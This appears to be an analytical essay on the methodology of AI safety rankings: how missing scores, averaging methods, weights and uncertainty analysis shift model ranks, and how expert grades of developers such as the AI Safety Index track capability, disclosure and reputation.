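Qwen's missing result for Agent Red Teaming affects its rank much more. Averaging the other five scores gives the same result as filling the gap with their average, 56.3. Adeleke and colleagues make the same point about leaving gaps in their country data. A score of 56.3 would make Qwen the third most resistant to attack of the eight models, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 68.0, but nothing in the data supports that. The models do worse on Agent Red Teaming than on most of the other tests, so leaving it out improves almost any model's average.

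| How to handle the gap | Qwen's score on Agent Red Teaming | Qwen's average | Qwen's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the other five tests | 56.3 (implied) | 56.3 | 5 |
| Use the mean of the other seven models | 71.7 | 58.9 | 6 |
| Use DeepSeek V4 Pro's score | 90.9 | 62.1 | 7 |
| Drop the test for every model | none | 56.3 | 7 |

Qwen keeps fifth place only if its true score is below 64.5, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored that low. If its true score is above 79.8, it would rank seventh. The last row is the only one that compares all eight models on the same tests without guessing a score, but it drops a test of something important to include one model.

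Without virology, Grok 4.3 falls to fifth place, partly because Qwen overtakes it with an average inflated by a missing score. If that score is filled in with either of the two values, Qwen stays behind Grok, which falls only to fourth.

An index maker could estimate Qwen's missing score better by using its capability score. Agent Red Teaming scores follow capability very closely among the other seven models, and Qwen's capability score lies between those of GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Using their Agent Red Teaming scores of 75.8 and 90.9 would put Qwen sixth or seventh. But this method builds capability into the safety score, so a test for confounding on the filled-in data would partly reflect the guess. The safest course is to publish the rank as "5 to 7" and mark the test as missing.

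Averaging only the available test results also gives developers a reason to avoid some tests. A company that expects to do badly on one test can raise its average by making its model hard to test, for example by delaying access. Filling gaps with a poor score removes that incentive, but it penalizes companies whose models the evaluators haven't got round to testing.

The audit of the country index compared the index's method of filling in missing data with entering zeros. Most countries' ranks barely changed, but Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine each moved by ten places or more. According to the audit, their ranks may reflect the method more than their policies. This kind of check takes little effort and identifies the entries whose ranks need a warning.

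### A score of zero in HELM Safety

In the 2026 HELM Safety results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's printed average of 0.87 leaves out its zero on BBQ. The mean of all five scores is 0.70.

Gemini's printed average of 0.87 ties it with Grok 4.3 for fourth place. Counting the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and put Gemini seventh, ahead of only Mistral Large 3. HELM Safety averages all five benchmarks, so either the zero is a real score and the printed average is wrong, or the zero stands for a missing result and should not appear as a score.

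The published records don't show which explanation for the zero is correct. Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* page describes HELM's test as forced multiple choice with the randomness in the model's answers turned off, but doesn't mention the zero. The public folders of HELM Safety results that Stanford NLP hosts date from May 2025, before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. Answers in the wrong format are still a likely explanation.

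The previous year's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 on BBQ. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched that score, its average would be 0.89 and it would rank fourth without a tie. If it had only guessed and got a third of its answers right, its average would be 0.76 and it would still rank seventh. One doubtful score on one benchmark therefore moves a leading model by three places, and an index maker who finds such a score should rerun the test before publishing any rank.

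### Averages that let strengths offset weaknesses

In an arithmetic mean, any strength can offset any weakness. Grok 4.3 ranks third on the Risk Index, where lower scores are better, even though its score of 90.1 on Agent Red Teaming is almost as bad as the worst model's. It offsets this with the lowest score on TextQuests, 3.9, and the second lowest on virology. For a business that wants to run Grok as an agent, good behavior in TextQuests' adventure games would do little to make up for the poor Agent Red Teaming result.

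A geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, reduces how much a high score on one test can offset a low score on another. A model that scores 90 and 10 on two safety tests has an arithmetic mean of 50, the same as a model that scores 50 on both. The first model's geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30, while the second's is still 50.

Lower scores on the Risk Index mean safer models, so one very good result would pull a geometric mean of the printed scores down sharply, even if the other results were bad. Subtracting every score from 100 before averaging fixes this. The geometric means are then 63.7 for Claude Opus 4.7, 51.1 for GPT-5.5, 44.1 for Grok 4.3, 27.8 for GLM-5.1, 22.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20.3 for Qwen (on its five tests). DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3 both get exactly 0.

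They get 0 because neither refused any virology questions, and a geometric mean is 0 whenever one of the scores is 0. If DeepSeek had refused 0.5% of the questions, its geometric mean would have been 18.8. A difference of 0.5 percentage points is within the noise of almost any test, so a geometric mean is a poor choice when scores come close to zero.

Adeleke and colleagues had the same difficulty, because many countries have no policy in some areas. When they tested geometric means in their audit, they added 50 to every score first and subtracted 50 from the result. Applying this method to the Risk Index restores the order given by the arithmetic mean, with scores from 64 for Claude Opus 4.7 down to 27 for Mistral Large 3. The larger the added constant, the less the method penalizes weaknesses and the closer the result comes to the arithmetic mean.

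A minimum threshold doesn't let strengths offset a weakness at all. For instance, if any model scoring above 90 on either virology or Agent Red Teaming failed, only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would pass. Grok 4.3 would fail by 0.1 points, but it would pass if the limit for Agent Red Teaming were 91. Thresholds suit harms that no other quality can excuse, but they can make a tiny difference in scores decide whether a model passes. The choice of threshold therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the models' scores, and the threshold needs a margin for noise.

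A penalty is a milder option. The country index multiplies a country's score by 0.96 if its government uses one AI system that the index classes as an unacceptable risk, by 0.93 for two, by 0.91 for three and by 0.90 for four or more. Adeleke and colleagues want to ensure that good performance elsewhere cannot fully offset such misuse. But the penalty is small enough that a country with a score of 80 and four of these systems ends up with 72, still ahead of one that scores 70 and has none. Each additional system also lowers the score by less than the one before, and any beyond the fourth don't lower it at all.

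An index maker who can't say how much less of one harm makes up for more of another should at least flag any model that does very badly on any one test, whichever method they choose.

### Finding the range of ranks

There is more than one defensible way to scale scores, handle missing data, set weights and average the results. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the ranking depends on these choices together. Such robustness checks are a standard step in building an index. The usual guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the Joint Research Centre. A summary of its steps by Saisana (2008), a co-author, puts robustness and sensitivity directly after weighting and aggregation.

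The index maker first lists every choice that could reasonably have been made differently, along with its alternatives. A computer then picks one alternative at random for each choice, recalculates the index and records every entry's rank. For weights, it can draw a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 for each of six tests and divide each by their sum, which keeps every weight between about 6% and 38%. After a few thousand repeats, the index maker reports each entry's median rank and its rank range, the set of positions it took. Varying the choices together is important because one can change the effect of another, as happened with the missing Qwen score when virology was left out.

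With only a few alternatives, every combination can be tried. The Risk Index could use raw or normalised scores, include all six tests or any five, and replace Qwen's missing Agent Red Teaming score with the average of its other tests, the mean of the other models or DeepSeek's score. Leaving out Agent Red Teaming removes the need for the third choice, so there are 2 × (6 × 3 + 1) = 38 versions. All of them use an arithmetic mean with equal weights.

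| Model | Published rank | Median rank | Rank range | Versions with the published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 35 of 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2 | 1–3 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 3 | 2–5 | 27 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 3–6 | 30 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 5 | 6 | 3–7 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5 | 4–6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 7 | 5–7 | 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 38 |

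The top and bottom of the ranking change little across the 38 versions. Claude Opus 4.7 loses first place only when the scores are normalised and virology is left out. The middle is much less certain. Qwen's published rank, for example, is unusually high, since it ranks lower than fifth in 31 of the versions. These counts aren't probabilities, because some versions are more reasonable than others.

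The audit compared 47 versions of the country index. Forty-two of them combined one of seven normalisation methods, one of three sets of weights and one of two kinds of mean. The other five were based on ranks or on comparing countries in pairs. Changing the weights affected the ranking more than changing the normalisation, which made little difference. Geometric means were among the most disruptive choices, especially when combined with equal weights. Norway came first throughout the published range. China, ranked 42nd in the index, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, ranged from 48th to 79th.

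Those ranges leave out the choices that change the ranking most. Adeleke and colleagues calculated them from only the 15 versions that used arithmetic means and the simplest kinds of normalisation, and dropped each country's highest and lowest rank. They argue that this stays closer to the index's own method. Excluding an unsuitable method is reasonable, but excluding one because it moves the ranks would defeat the purpose of the analysis, so analysts should give the reason for each exclusion before they see the results. Even across these 15 versions, before the highest and lowest ranks were dropped, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

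The Risk Index ranges depend in the same way on how much the weights may vary. Mistral Large 3 comes last in all 38 versions, but it scores slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7 on TextQuests (19.5 against 20.8, where lower is better), so an index that gave TextQuests nearly all the weight would put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. The seven models with complete results form 21 pairs, and in only three pairs is one model at least as good as the other on every test. GPT-5.5 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro, and both Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Mistral Large 3. A safety index based almost entirely on adventure games would be hard to defend, so the narrower ranges are more informative, but they rest on a judgement about which weights are reasonable.

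Rank ranges should also allow for noise in the scores. Scale Labs does this on its Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard, where a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% intervals lie entirely above its own. The models listed second to sixth have accuracies between 44.3% and 46.5%, with margins of about two points, so all five share second place. A random analysis can include this noise by drawing each score from its interval before every recalculation. The Future of Life Institute publishes no intervals for the Risk Index, so the ranges in the table are too narrow by an unknown amount.

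### Stable ranks that measure the wrong thing

A ranking can stay stable under all of these changes and still be a ranking of capability. In the earlier averaging calculation, every indicator contained the same mix of capability and safety, so any set of weights that adds up to 1 leaves that mix unchanged and affects only the noise. With enough indicators, the noise would be small and the ranks would hardly move however the index maker varied the weights. Uncertainty analysis would then give narrow rank ranges for an index that mostly measured capability.

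Leaving out one indicator at a time wouldn't reveal the confounding, because capability also affects the remaining indicators. The confounder helps make the ranking stable, since indicators that share a strong cause agree with one another. An index maker who dropped the tests that made the ranks unstable could therefore remove the ones least affected by capability. In the Risk Index, TextQuests is the test that agrees least with the others, and its capability correlation is −0.36.

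Saisana's list of steps includes examining the index's links with other variables, after testing robustness. For the Risk Index, the obvious variable is capability. Across the 38 versions, the rank correlation between the index and capability ranges from 0.48, when Agent Red Teaming is left out, to 0.79, when virology is left out and Qwen's gap is filled with the mean. It never falls below 0.40, which Ren and colleagues treat as the limit for a low correlation. Eight models are too few to show how strong the link is in general, and changing the weights can't explain it. An index maker would need to apply the adjustments and matched comparisons described earlier to more models.

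## Rankings of developers: company size, disclosure and expert grades

Rankings of developers depend mostly on expert grades. Capability can influence these grades, as it influences benchmark scores, and so can a company's budget, how much it publishes and what the experts already think of it. The AI Safety Index is the best case to examine because the Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw.

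### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it in grading sheets, one for each of six domains. Seven experts in machine learning and governance then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded all six. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, and the institute asked them in the sheets to apply absolute standards instead of comparing companies with one another. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

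The table gives the results and the number of indicators in each domain. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

| Company | Risk Assessment (6) | Current Harms (9) | Safety Frameworks (4) | Existential Safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information Sharing (10) | Published score | Average of the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
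| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 | 0.23 |
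| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The six domains have equal weights but different numbers of indicators, so the weights of individual indicators differ. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing. If reviewers weighed the indicators in a domain equally, whistleblowing would make up 3/4 × 1/6 = 12.5% of the overall score, and the four safety benchmarks in Current Harms would make up 4/9 × 1/6 = 7.4%. Nobody outside the panel knows the actual weights, which may differ between reviewers.

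The letters only approximate the domain scores, which the institute doesn't publish. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East (2026) gives OpenAI's score for Risk Assessment as 2.54. That is closer to a B− (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) in the table, so the institute seems to round down. An F could therefore stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Rounding down would also explain why the letters average less than the published score for every company.

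### Reweighting the domains

On these letter grades, Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI does at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind does better than Meta. Reweighting the domains therefore cannot reverse the order of these four, although two of them tie if all the weight goes to domains where they have the same grade. In 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, one company does at least as well as the other in every domain. The same was true of only a quarter of the pairs among the 18 agent models that Wang and colleagues compared.

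With the unrounded scores, a change in weights is slightly more able to alter the ranking. OpenAI leads Risk Assessment by at most 2.54 − 2.30 = 0.24 points, since Anthropic also has a C+. If the lead were that large, Anthropic would be 0.50 points ahead on the average of the other five domains, and OpenAI would overtake it only if Risk Assessment had more than 0.50 / (0.24 + 0.50) = 68% of the weight. Google DeepMind has the same letter as OpenAI in three domains, so extreme weights might reverse the order of those two as well.

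The Current Harms domain has the largest effect on the order of the other companies. It covers benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use. It is the best domain for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but xAI does badly in it. Without it, xAI rises from seventh place to fifth on the letter grades, with an average of 0.54 against 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.34 for Z.ai. If Current Harms had more than 39% of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta.

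xAI would probably rise in the ranking without Current Harms, but rounding makes this uncertain. Its published score of 0.65 implies a total of 3.9 points over the six domains, of which Current Harms contributed between 0 and 0.7. Its average over the other five domains is therefore between 0.64 and 0.78, compared with 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai. xAI would come fifth if its score for Current Harms was below about 0.3.

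Two of the nine indicators in Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use, are new in this edition. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of people, including minors. xAI's fall from fourth place in the previous edition therefore partly reflects a change in what the institute measures.

### Where capability and money enter

Capability affects which companies are ranked, because the institute selects them partly from a capability leaderboard. A developer with modest models and careful practices would probably never enter the ranking. The institute also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral, the only European company, would have been included regardless of its capability. DeepSeek missed the capability criterion, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.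 Mistral and DeepSeek took the two lowest places.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of AI agents on the market, has a similar limitation. The paper acknowledges that its selection criteria, which include search volume and market capitalisation, favour well-funded companies.

Some indicators, such as outside testing before release and bounties for people who report flaws, also look expensive to satisfy. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found on these two.

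| Company | Outside organisations involved | Largest bounty | Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | $35,000 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 5 | $25,000 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | $20,000 | C+ |
| Meta | 8 | $30,000, for privacy and security flaws | D+ |
| xAI | None specified | $20,000, for conventional security flaws | D− |
| Z.ai | None, according to the company | None found | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | None found | None found | F |

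Any company that can train a large model can afford bounties of this size, so the lack of a programme is poor evidence that a company is short of money. Outside testing takes more staff time. Weaker models may also attract less interest from government institutes and specialist testers, which presumably prefer to spend their time on the models that worry them most.

The most expensive indicator is probably the human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether access to a model helps people with a dangerous task, such as laboratory work on a virus. No company reported such a trial for its current flagship. The sheets include earlier trials of Anthropic's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an industry body helped pay for the Gemini study. Reviewers may have given some credit for these trials.

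Cost can't explain most of the gap between companies, because many of the indicators that cost least to satisfy show the same pattern. Information Sharing covers actions such as publishing a model's standing instructions, signing voluntary codes and answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. None of these needs a laboratory, yet the letter grades for Information Sharing have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with those for Risk Assessment. On its website, the institute introduces its recommendations as things companies can do "with relatively modest effort". That is true of its recommendation that DeepSeek publish a whistleblowing policy, but less true of its recommendation that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule their safety advisers.

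It is also reasonable to expect more thorough testing from the leading companies, because their models can do more damage. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the grading sheets list as context, place their main duties on "large frontier developers". Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, complains that companies have backed away from promises to release systems only with safety measures appropriate to the systems' capabilities. On this view, expensive tests belong in the index even if only rich companies can afford them.

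This argument justifies including the tests but not grading every company on the same scale. If duties grow with capability, a company with a weaker model should need less testing than the leaders to earn the same grade. The institute applies one standard "regardless of company size or geography". Grading by capability tier would fit the argument better and probably narrow the gap between the top and bottom grades. Mistral would still have to do some testing to show that its model is weak enough to need less.

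### Practices that outsiders cannot see

The institute acknowledges that it depends on public information. It can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It leaves out some important practices, such as spending on security to prevent theft of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It also warns that the index may undervalue safety culture, that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate current harm, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

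A company that follows a safety practice without disclosing it can get the same grade as a company that doesn't follow it. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, while for DeepSeek the sheet records only that there was no public mention of any. Both companies got an F for Risk Assessment, although the evidence about Z.ai is much firmer. Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret a lack of public information. When assessing governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

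Other studies also depend on what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives a company no point for a commitment when it finds no relevant evidence. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about protecting model weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies in their Transparency Index disclosed measures to protect weights, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, and some companies may have improved their security in the meantime, but at least part of the increase probably came from companies publishing more rather than protecting their models better.

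Public disclosures can understate or overstate what companies do. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of AI risk disclosures by the world's largest companies, says it probably underestimates what they do because it relies on public documents. It also cites earlier research showing that companies can publish ethical principles without changing their practices. It suggests checking disclosures against interviews, incident reports and enforcement actions.

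*The 2025 AI Agent Index* has a simple partial remedy, which is to record "None found" when there is no public information and "None" when a practice is confirmed to be absent. An index maker could also calculate each company's score twice, counting unknowns first as failures and then as average performance. In the AI Safety Index, this would matter mostly for the lower half. Mistral, in last place, is 0.55 points behind Z.ai in fifth, which is equivalent to 3.3 points in a single domain. If Mistral had undisclosed work worth a B+ in a domain where it scored zero, counting that work would bring it level with Z.ai. Meta would need more than undisclosed work worth an A in one domain to catch Google DeepMind.

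The institute's survey reveals some practices that companies have not made public. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but the survey let Meta and Google DeepMind share details of theirs. The institute therefore has more complete evidence on companies that answer, and judges the others on public information alone. The five companies that answered average 1.83 points, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't.

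Answering also counts directly, as one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. If reviewers gave an A for answering and an F for not answering, and weighted all ten indicators equally, answering would add 4.0 / (10 × 6) = 0.07 points to the overall score. That is small, but it is several times Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer. An index maker can avoid this by using the answers as evidence without giving credit for answering, and by publishing a second set of scores based only on public evidence.

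A company's silence is especially hard to interpret in comparisons across countries. According to the grading sheets, Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they follow national rules and technical standards, which may shape their conduct even in draft form. Reviewers therefore had to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. The sheets list all three Chinese developers as watermarking their text, citing a national standard that requires it. In its recommendations, however, the institute attributes these companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety.

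### Whether reputation makes the domains agree

The letter grades are surprisingly well correlated across domains. When the letters are converted to numbers, the average correlation between two domains is 0.85, and a plain average of the six captures about 88% of their variance. By comparison, the capability benchmarks in the Safetywashing study had an average correlation of only 0.675. The exception is Current Harms, which has an average correlation of 0.72 with the other five domains, while those five average 0.92 with one another.

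A company could score well in every domain because its safety practices are good. Managers who take safety seriously are likely to test models carefully, write a proper framework and protect staff who report problems. Resources and openness could also raise every domain score, as could counting the same evidence more than once. For example, publishing a detailed safety framework gives a company evidence for Safety Frameworks, but may also raise its scores in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing.

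Another possibility is a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects judgements of their particular qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were more closely correlated than he thought plausible. A reviewer who considers Anthropic a responsible company might read a vague passage in its framework generously and a similar passage from xAI with suspicion.

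The conditions for a halo effect were present, because reviewers knew which company they were grading and each could grade several domains. The grading sheets showed each company's name at the top of its column and on the form where reviewers entered their grades. Hiding the names would not help much, because anyone who works in the field can recognise a company from its models and policies. Staff could still remove identifying details from some documents, such as whistleblowing policies, before reviewers grade them.

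The institute could test for a halo effect with the individual grades, which it keeps confidential. Suppose that companies' true quality in two domains correlates at 0.5, and that a reviewer's general impression adds as much variance to each grade as the true quality does. If one reviewer grades both domains, the grades correlate at

(0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75

because the impression is the same in both. If two reviewers with unrelated impressions grade one domain each, the correlation is only 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. A large difference between the two figures would reveal a halo effect. But the test would miss a reputation that all the reviewers share, perhaps because they read the same news.

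The published comments suggest that reviewers looked at the details. They gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy but marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They ranked Anthropic first but criticised it for weakening its promise to pause development and for its military work. Z.ai got a C− for Current Harms despite an F in three other domains.

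Current Harms also contains the most evidence from outside tests. Its grades may agree less with those in the other domains because documents or reputation raised grades there. The weaker agreement could also arise because a company's conduct is partly separate from its models' behaviour. We can't distinguish these explanations from the letter grades alone.

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. A halo effect, in which reviewers' grades partly reflect a company's existing reputation, would weaken that pressure. A company with a bad reputation would gain less than it should from improving, and one with a good reputation could let its practices slip without its grade falling as much as it should.

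### Comparing the grades with capability and company size

The overall scores follow capability very closely. Eight of the nine companies have a flagship model in the earlier table of capability scores, which leaves out Meta. Ranked by capability, their order is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. The AI Safety Index swaps the first two and also DeepSeek and xAI, so the squared rank differences add up to 4:

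ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (8 × 63) = 0.95

The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.75 to 0.99. Only 23 of the 40,320 possible orders of eight companies would match the capability ranking this well. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI nearly tie on capability, but the correlation stays between 0.74 and 0.98 however those four are ordered. The correlation is 0.94 without DeepSeek and Mistral, the two companies whose places in the capability ranking are doubtful.

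Expert grades of companies therefore follow capability more closely than the four model benchmarks, whose correlations with capability were 0.62 to 0.68. The grades may still be right, since the developers of the most capable models may also be the most careful. But readers can't use the index to judge whether a company is careful for its level of capability, because nearly all the companies lie on the same line when grades are plotted against capability. Adding a few developers with weaker models and a reputation for careful work would make it easier to separate care from capability.

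The link with company size is much weaker, at least if size refers to the whole business. Wan and colleagues divide AI developers into established technology firms and start-ups. By their division, the established firms in the AI Safety Index are Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI, which owns the social network X. These four firms score 1.21 on average. The five start-ups, counting Z.ai as one, average 1.32 and rank first, second, fifth, eighth and ninth.

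However, "start-up" is a misleading label for the top two. Wan and colleagues themselves describe OpenAI as the world's most valuable private company. Spending on AI, or the number of people who work on safety, would measure size better than the age of the business, and might well correlate with the scores. Most of these companies don't publish such figures, so an index maker who suspects that size affects the scores should ask for them in the survey.

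### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates how well companies identify and manage risks. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. No company was rated better than "weak". The AI Safety Index ranks these five companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind are swapped. The rank correlation between the two is 0.90.

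That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, and much of the evidence for them, from SaferAI, although the institute's reviewers do their own grading. Both organisations also rely heavily on what companies have published.

Google DeepMind's low rating is more informative. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that Google does some good safety research but makes few firm commitments in its policies. Google's enormous resources evidently weren't enough to get it a high rating. The rating may understate how careful the company is if it does more than it promises, or it may be fair, since a company can quietly drop a practice it never promised to keep.

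### A ranking of disclosure, led by IBM

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index helps separate company size from disclosure, because it measures only disclosure and includes several companies that don't make leading models. Wan and colleagues report that two members of the index's team independently scored every company on each yes-or-no indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The AI Safety Index gives no agreement rate for its reviewers.

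| Company | Transparency score | Flagship model's weights | Who prepared the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Closed | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Open | Company |
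| Alibaba | 26 | Open | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Closed | Index team |

The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). The higher scores must be correct, because only they produce the published average of 40.69.

Size has no clear effect on these scores. Wan and colleagues report that established firms do slightly better than start-ups, with averages of 46.4 and 35.6. But the 46.4 leaves out xAI, which they list as an established firm. Counting xAI as one changes the averages to 41.0 for established firms and 40.4 for start-ups. Without IBM, the established firms would average 30.2.

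Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, rank in the middle of the table. They score slightly higher than the other eight companies on how people use their models and considerably lower on how they built them. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers have the resources to write detailed usage policies but guard information about data and computing power more closely than small ones do. Size may therefore raise some scores and lower others, with little effect on the total.

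Company size may still affect scores on the AI Safety Index, even though the Transparency Index shows no size effect. The Transparency Index has 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, where secrecy lowers large developers' scores. The AI Safety Index has hardly any of these and many more on policies and testing, where resources help.

Open weights don't guarantee a high score either. The five companies with open flagship models average 50, against 35 for the others, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30. A company can let anyone download its model without saying what data it was trained on. The type of customer may matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68, perhaps because business customers want to know about the models they build on.

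Companies that prepared their own reports for the index average 54 points, and those whose reports were prepared by the index team average 25. Some of this gap exists because open companies are more willing to take part. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators based on publicly visible facts, such as whether the weights are available. Companies that prepared reports scored 4.6 out of 6, and the others scored 3.5. The ratio is 1.3, compared with 2.2 on the full index, so the reports themselves probably account for much of the gap. The average rose by another 9.7 points after companies saw their first scores and replied.

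A developer can raise its score by putting effort into its report. In an index of transparency this is partly legitimate, since the reports become public and the disclosures are real. In an index of safety the same effort would be a confounder, because skill at filling in a form has little to do with how dangerous a model is. IBM, for example, clearly took the exercise seriously. Wan and colleagues note that almost all of its answers follow the format of the examples they had sent out.

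The scores also can't show whether what a company discloses is good or bad. IBM earned a point for publishing risk results, including a score of 0.85 for avoiding explicit content, and would have earned the same point with a score of 0.20. Other indicators, such as those on water use in training and the company's organisation chart, have little to do with safety.

Eight companies appear in both indices, and their ranks correlate at 0.79, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.96. A ranking meant to measure only disclosure is therefore fairly close to one meant to measure safety practices. Some indicators overlap, such as those on bug bounties and whistleblowing, but most of the Transparency Index covers other topics. The correlation is consistent with disclosure raising safety grades, but the most open companies may also be the most careful.

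### What sustainability ratings show about size and disagreement

The best-studied parallel is the rating of companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Investors have used these ratings for decades, and researchers can compare hundreds or thousands of companies instead of nine.

Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2020), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, studied Thomson Reuters' ESG ratings. Larger companies tended to score higher, as did companies with more available data and more resources for providing it. The researchers questioned whether such a score measures sustainability. Their results are correlations, so larger companies may also run some things better. But a big sustainability department can raise a company's score just by documenting more.

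Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six ESG rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that their ratings correlated at 0.54 on average. Differences in measurement, where agencies use different indicators for the same thing, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Differences in scope, where agencies cover different topics, accounted for 38%, and differences in weights accounted for 6%.

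If rankings of AI developers are similar, how indicators are measured deserves more attention than how they are weighted. The AI Safety Index fits this so far, since no reasonable set of weights changes its top three. On outside testing, OpenAI does much better than Anthropic when the measure is the number of organisations each company names. But OpenAI told the institute that outside tests of its model finished only after broad internal use had begun, while Meta's finished before. An index that measured timing would put Meta ahead of OpenAI on this indicator, with no change in either company's practices.

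Berg and his co-authors also found what they call a rater effect. A company that did well with an agency in one category tended to do well with the same agency in others, even after allowing for how other agencies judged it. They suggest this may happen because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so a good overall impression affects every category. They also learned that some agencies don't allow a good score on an indicator if the company leaves the matching survey question blank. Both explanations could apply to ratings of AI developers. An index could address the first by spreading the domains among more reviewers, and the second by separating unanswered questions from bad answers.

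Studying disagreement among raters can't reveal a bias they all share, such as a preference for large companies. To find one, researchers have to compare the ratings with independent data, such as incident records, inspection results or employee counts.
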